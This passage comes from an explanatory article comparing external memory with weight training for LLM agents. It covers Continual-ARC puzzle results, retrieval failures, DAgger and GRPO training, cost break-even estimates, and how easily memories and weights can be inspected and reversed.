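| GLM, program library | 0.68 (0.49 to 0.87) | 0.81 (0.59 to 1.00) | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.14) |
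| Qwen, own notes | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.03) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Qwen, demonstration cache | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.51) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Qwen, told to store programs | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.13) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Qwen, program library | 0.43 (0.25 to 0.64) | 0.65 (0.46 to 0.86) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| Qwen, trained on GLM's moves | 0.43 (0.33 to 0.54) | 0.57 (0.48 to 0.67) | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) |

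Both models saved less when left to take their own notes than they did with the cache. GLM's notes still saved 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33) on familiar types over three runs, about half as much as the cache. On new types, they saved 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) with many repeats of the second test.

GLM could clearly specialise when given instructions on what to store, but much of its success depended on those instructions. The researchers wrote them knowing that every rule could be expressed as a program and tested against examples. The 0.62 therefore shows how well GLM follows a good memory procedure, and the 0.12 is a better guide to what it does without one. Qwen couldn't carry out the procedure even with the instructions.

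A setup fault kept some of prime-agent's built-in tools from loading, including one that reviews the store. The model could still write to the store directly, and when the researchers replayed several hundred puzzles with the tools installed, the costs changed by no more than chance would explain.

Results were similar on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Kimi K3.1 Pro saved nothing measurable with its own notes. When instructed to store programs, it saved 0.66 on familiar puzzle types and −0.01 on new ones. All these models are cheaper and weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may need less guidance.

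### Rules that didn't reach the model

GLM did poorly with its own notes mostly because of a retrieval failure. It wrote 106 entries, including a rule for every puzzle type, but prime-agent showed it at most six entries at the start of a puzzle and chose them before the puzzle's type was known. On 154 returns, the store already held an entry for the right type, but the entries shown to GLM included it on only 40.

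On those 40 returns, GLM solved every puzzle and used 10.6% of the budget. On the other 114, it solved 108 and used 23.7%, about the same as the reset agent's 24.7% on returns. The list may have favoured some types over others, so the comparison isn't perfect. But the software couldn't have picked entries according to how hard the current puzzle was, and the size of the gap suggests the rules were useful when the model saw them. The model could also search the store itself, but it searched or read it on only 43 of the 154 returns.

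Lenton and colleagues also ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in three agent programs, at three levels of reasoning effort. None of the programs saved a measurable amount with its normal settings, and each failed for a different reason. In prime-agent, an entry survives a session only if the model marks it as global, and Luna didn't do so in any of 600 sessions. The second, openclaw, copies a memory into its permanent file only after the model's own searches have found it several times, which never happened. The third, hermes-agent, loaded stored skills on nearly every return, but those skills mostly contained general advice.

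Asking Luna to record anything useful after each puzzle helped only partly. At high effort, the savings on familiar puzzle types were 0.42 (0.29 to 0.55) in prime-agent, but those in hermes-agent (0.18) and openclaw (0.07) could have been due to chance. In openclaw, Luna wrote 84 notes but opened a note named for the current type on only one of 131 returns to a familiar type. When the instructions also specified what to store and where to look for it, savings were between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three programs.

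### When remembered tasks went worse

One result for hermes-agent seems to show that relevant memories did harm. At low effort, the agent retrieved something that named the current puzzle type on 46 of its 175 returns. It solved 52% of those puzzles and used 72.7% of the budget. On the other 129 returns, it solved 81% and used 37.8%.

Harder puzzles could explain this. After a puzzle, hermes-agent reviews its work and writes files only if the model has used its tools at least ten times. Difficult puzzles probably take more tool use, so they are more likely to have files. Suppose that 60 of the 175 returns are hard puzzles, which the agent solves half the time, and 115 are easy ones, which it solves 85% of the time, and that memory makes no difference. If the agent retrieves files on 40 of the hard returns and 6 of the easy ones, its success rates will be

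with files: (40 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.85) / 46 ≈ 55%

without files: (20 × 0.5 + 109 × 0.85) / 129 ≈ 80%

These are close to the real figures, even though the files in this example do nothing.

The reset control also suggests that most of the 35-point gap in budget use probably comes from harder puzzles. If the files had caused the whole gap, they would have raised the average over all 200 puzzles by 46 × 35 / 200 ≈ 8 points, unless memory also brought large savings on other returns. The agent used 45.7% of the budget with its memory and 43.8% without it, a difference of only 1.9 points. The files may still have done some harm, since memory raised budget use by 3.2 points over three different task orders, with a standard error of 1.7. Comparing the 46 puzzles with the same puzzles in the reset run would help settle the question, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

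### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

The program library saved nothing on new puzzle types because a program stored for one type can't solve another. A better memory might have stored reusable parts, since many ARC rules combine the same basic operations, such as moving an object or filling an area.

The researchers tested this in two ways. First, they told GLM to keep a library of small, general functions. It wrote 75 functions, but only one was used in two different programs, and 21 of the 25 programs called a function that contained the whole solution. The saving on new types was −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.07). Then they gave GLM 131 functions that had been used to build the rules of the familiar puzzles. GLM used them in fewer than one in ten test puzzles and again saved nothing. A poor choice of what to store therefore can't be the only reason for the failure.

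Training did help on new types. Qwen solved 49% of the puzzles with unfamiliar rules after training, compared with 19% before. The training method, called DAgger, lets Qwen play, collects GLM's reply to each situation Qwen reaches, and trains Qwen to give the same reply. Because the situations come from Qwen's own play, they include the results of its mistakes.

Part of this improvement came from learning to operate prime-agent, not from getting better at puzzles. Before training, about two-thirds of Qwen's test puzzles ended because it hadn't written a readable action. Without prime-agent, the untrained model solved 32% of the new puzzles and used 73.2% of the budget. The trained model used 60.4%, so its saving relative to this stronger starting point was (73.2 − 60.4) / 73.2 ≈ 0.17, not 0.29. That is still larger than the saving from any of the memories on new puzzle types.

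The trained model also had the advantage of GLM's help. To test whether written advice from the same teacher would work as well, the researchers had GLM play all 200 puzzles and write notes for Qwen. They put all 71 files of notes, about 89,000 tokens, into every prompt. Qwen saved 0.64 (0.55 to 0.72) on familiar types, about as much as with training, but only 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) on new ones. Retrieval can't explain the small saving on new types, because every note was in the prompt.

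DAgger used 21,047 of GLM's replies, which contained about 240 times as much text as the notes. It also depended on a stronger teacher. When the researchers trained Qwen only on the puzzles it had won itself, learning stalled after a few early wins. The experiment shows that a small model can learn a transferable skill by imitating a better one, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent can learn such a skill by training on its own work.

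### Memory, training or both

Agents that learn only from their own attempts may benefit more from memory than from training. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, using Qwen3.5-9B for both and 109 tasks. They arranged the tasks in four sequences, each set in one environment: bugs in a single software project from SWE-bench Verified (22 tasks), file management in AppWorld (21), measurements in ScienceWorld (22) and faulty queries to one financial database from BIRD (44). They ran each sequence in five different orders. The agent made 16 attempts at each task before learning from it, and only those attempts counted towards its score.

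As memory, the software put complete past runs into the prompt, up to about 76,000 tokens, without searching or summarising them. The best version kept one successful run per task and stopped adding runs once the space was full.

The most successful training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. It gives each attempt i an advantage

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward of the group. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and success earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the actions in the successful runs more likely and those in the failed runs less likely. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, the agent learns nothing from them.

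The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Method | SWE-bench | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | BIRD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Training (GRPO) | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Memory | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Memory raised the average by 20.6 points, and adding training raised it by another 2.2. The second gain is small given the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points for the two averages, and the agent did worse on AppWorld with both memory and training than with memory alone. Adding training raised the average by 1.1 to 6.3 points across the four versions of the memory the researchers tried. Another training method, in which the model learns from its own answers after seeing feedback, lowered the average to 27.1% when used alone.

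Past runs gave the agent facts about its environment, so it spent fewer steps looking up documentation and searching code. But it also skipped checks that each new task needed. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 bill equally among four people. In one attempt with memory alone, it asked three roommates for $31.25 each and finished. With memory and training, it worked out the correct share of $29.75 and read the requests back before finishing. All 16 attempts at this task succeeded with memory and training, compared with 10 with memory alone. Training increased such checks in all four environments, though the experiment doesn't show that the checks caused the higher scores.

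These results don't necessarily contradict those of Lenton and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. In the experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, each new task took place in an environment the agent already knew, and the 21 AppWorld tasks were variations on seven templates. Most of the gain from memory therefore came from specialising in familiar environments and kinds of task. The software also put past runs into the prompt automatically, so the agent didn't have to decide what to store or where to look. The training signal was only the agent's own success or failure, which gives much less information per attempt than a stronger model's move at every step. On the longest sequence, the 44 database tasks, training did about as well as memory, so longer sequences might favour training more.

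### Training a model to use its memory

Training can also teach a model how to use past runs, while the memory supplies the details. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned models on easier groups of tasks and tested them on harder groups left out of training. In ALFWorld, for example, a model might be trained to clean objects and then tested on heating one. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model saw only the task, while in the other version each training prompt also contained two retrieved runs. The table gives success rates in per cent for Ministral 3-8B.

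| Method | ALFWorld, trained groups | ALFWorld, new groups | ScienceWorld, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval without training | 54.8 | 47.5 | 18.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 98.6 | 34.4 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, retrieval added at the test | 97.3 | 67.2 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with retrieved runs | 97.3 | 88.5 | 42.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that was nearly perfect on the task groups it had practised but worse on the others than an untrained model with retrieval. Training with retrieved runs kept almost all of the performance on the practised groups and greatly improved performance on the others. The other three models showed the same improvement in ALFWorld. In ScienceWorld, the smallest model, Gemma 3-4B, solved only about 6% of the new tasks with this method, no more than it solved without any training.

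The model had not been trained on the harder kinds of task, but its memory contained a scripted expert's runs of them. The results therefore show that a model can learn to follow relevant examples better, but not that it can do new kinds of task without them. With no examples in memory, the model lost its advantage in ALFWorld over a model given ordinary fine-tuning.

Failed attempts were sometimes useful examples. In another test, the trained Ministral model received only its own first attempt at each ALFWorld task as an example. All 61 first attempts had failed, but they still helped it substantially on the second try. In ScienceWorld, its own attempts made it perform worse. The researchers suggest that the training runs there were less varied, which may have left the model less able to learn from mistakes.

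### Cost, transfer, inspection and reversal

Training costs more at the start, while a memory adds to the cost of every later task. For one sequence of 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues spent an estimated $1,182 on computing time to train Qwen and $71 on GLM's replies. Much of this was unnecessary, since 152 of the 177 rounds of training left the model unchanged. A prompt with 76,000 tokens of past runs costs about 0.14 cents per call, at the discounted price they list for repeated text with this model. If an agent makes 20 calls per task, its memory costs about 2.7 cents per task and would cost as much as the training after about 46,000 tasks. Larger models cost more to run and to train, so the break-even point varies widely.

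A memory system can also achieve similar results to training for much less money. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a memory system with WebRL, a trained agent, using the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model for both. Both practised on WebArena tasks and then attempted 165 others. The memory system came close to WebRL's success rate and cost $200, while WebRL cost $9,900. The conditions favoured training, because the agents had a large set of practice tasks and couldn't learn during the test.

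Neither memory nor weight training transfers reliably to a different environment. Mirtaheri and colleagues took agents trained with both methods and moved their memories into the other three environments. Memories from every other environment raised success on the software bugs, perhaps because they showed a general way to work through a task, but lowered it on AppWorld. Moving only the trained weights had mixed effects. The researchers tested only one agent per environment for each of two memory designs, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

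Training isn't always slower to adapt when facts change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared prompt rewriting with training on tasks that arrived in stages. Prompt-rewriting methods, including ACE, learned each stage quickly but did worse on later stages. Training a model to imitate improved answers retained knowledge well but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning during the task sequence handled changed facts best, although noisy rewards could mislead it.

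A memory is much easier to inspect than a model's weights. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of what agents store outside their models, weights let a model work fast and generalise without looking anything up, but they tie knowledge and procedures together in one fixed object. In the Continual-ARC experiments, the researchers traced GLM's poor results to a list of six entries by reading its memory. To find out what training had taught Qwen, they had to run further tests, such as giving the untrained model the teacher's playing rules and measuring how much of the improvement these produced.

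A developer can delete one bad entry from a memory, but can usually only return a trained model to an earlier version, which also discards anything useful it has learned since. Combining memory with training makes mistakes harder to reverse, because deleting a bad entry that was in the prompt during training doesn't undo its effect on the weights. Clearing the whole memory may not restore the original agent either. When Mirtaheri and colleagues removed the memories from agents trained with both methods, the agents did worse on AppWorld than the original model with neither memory nor training.
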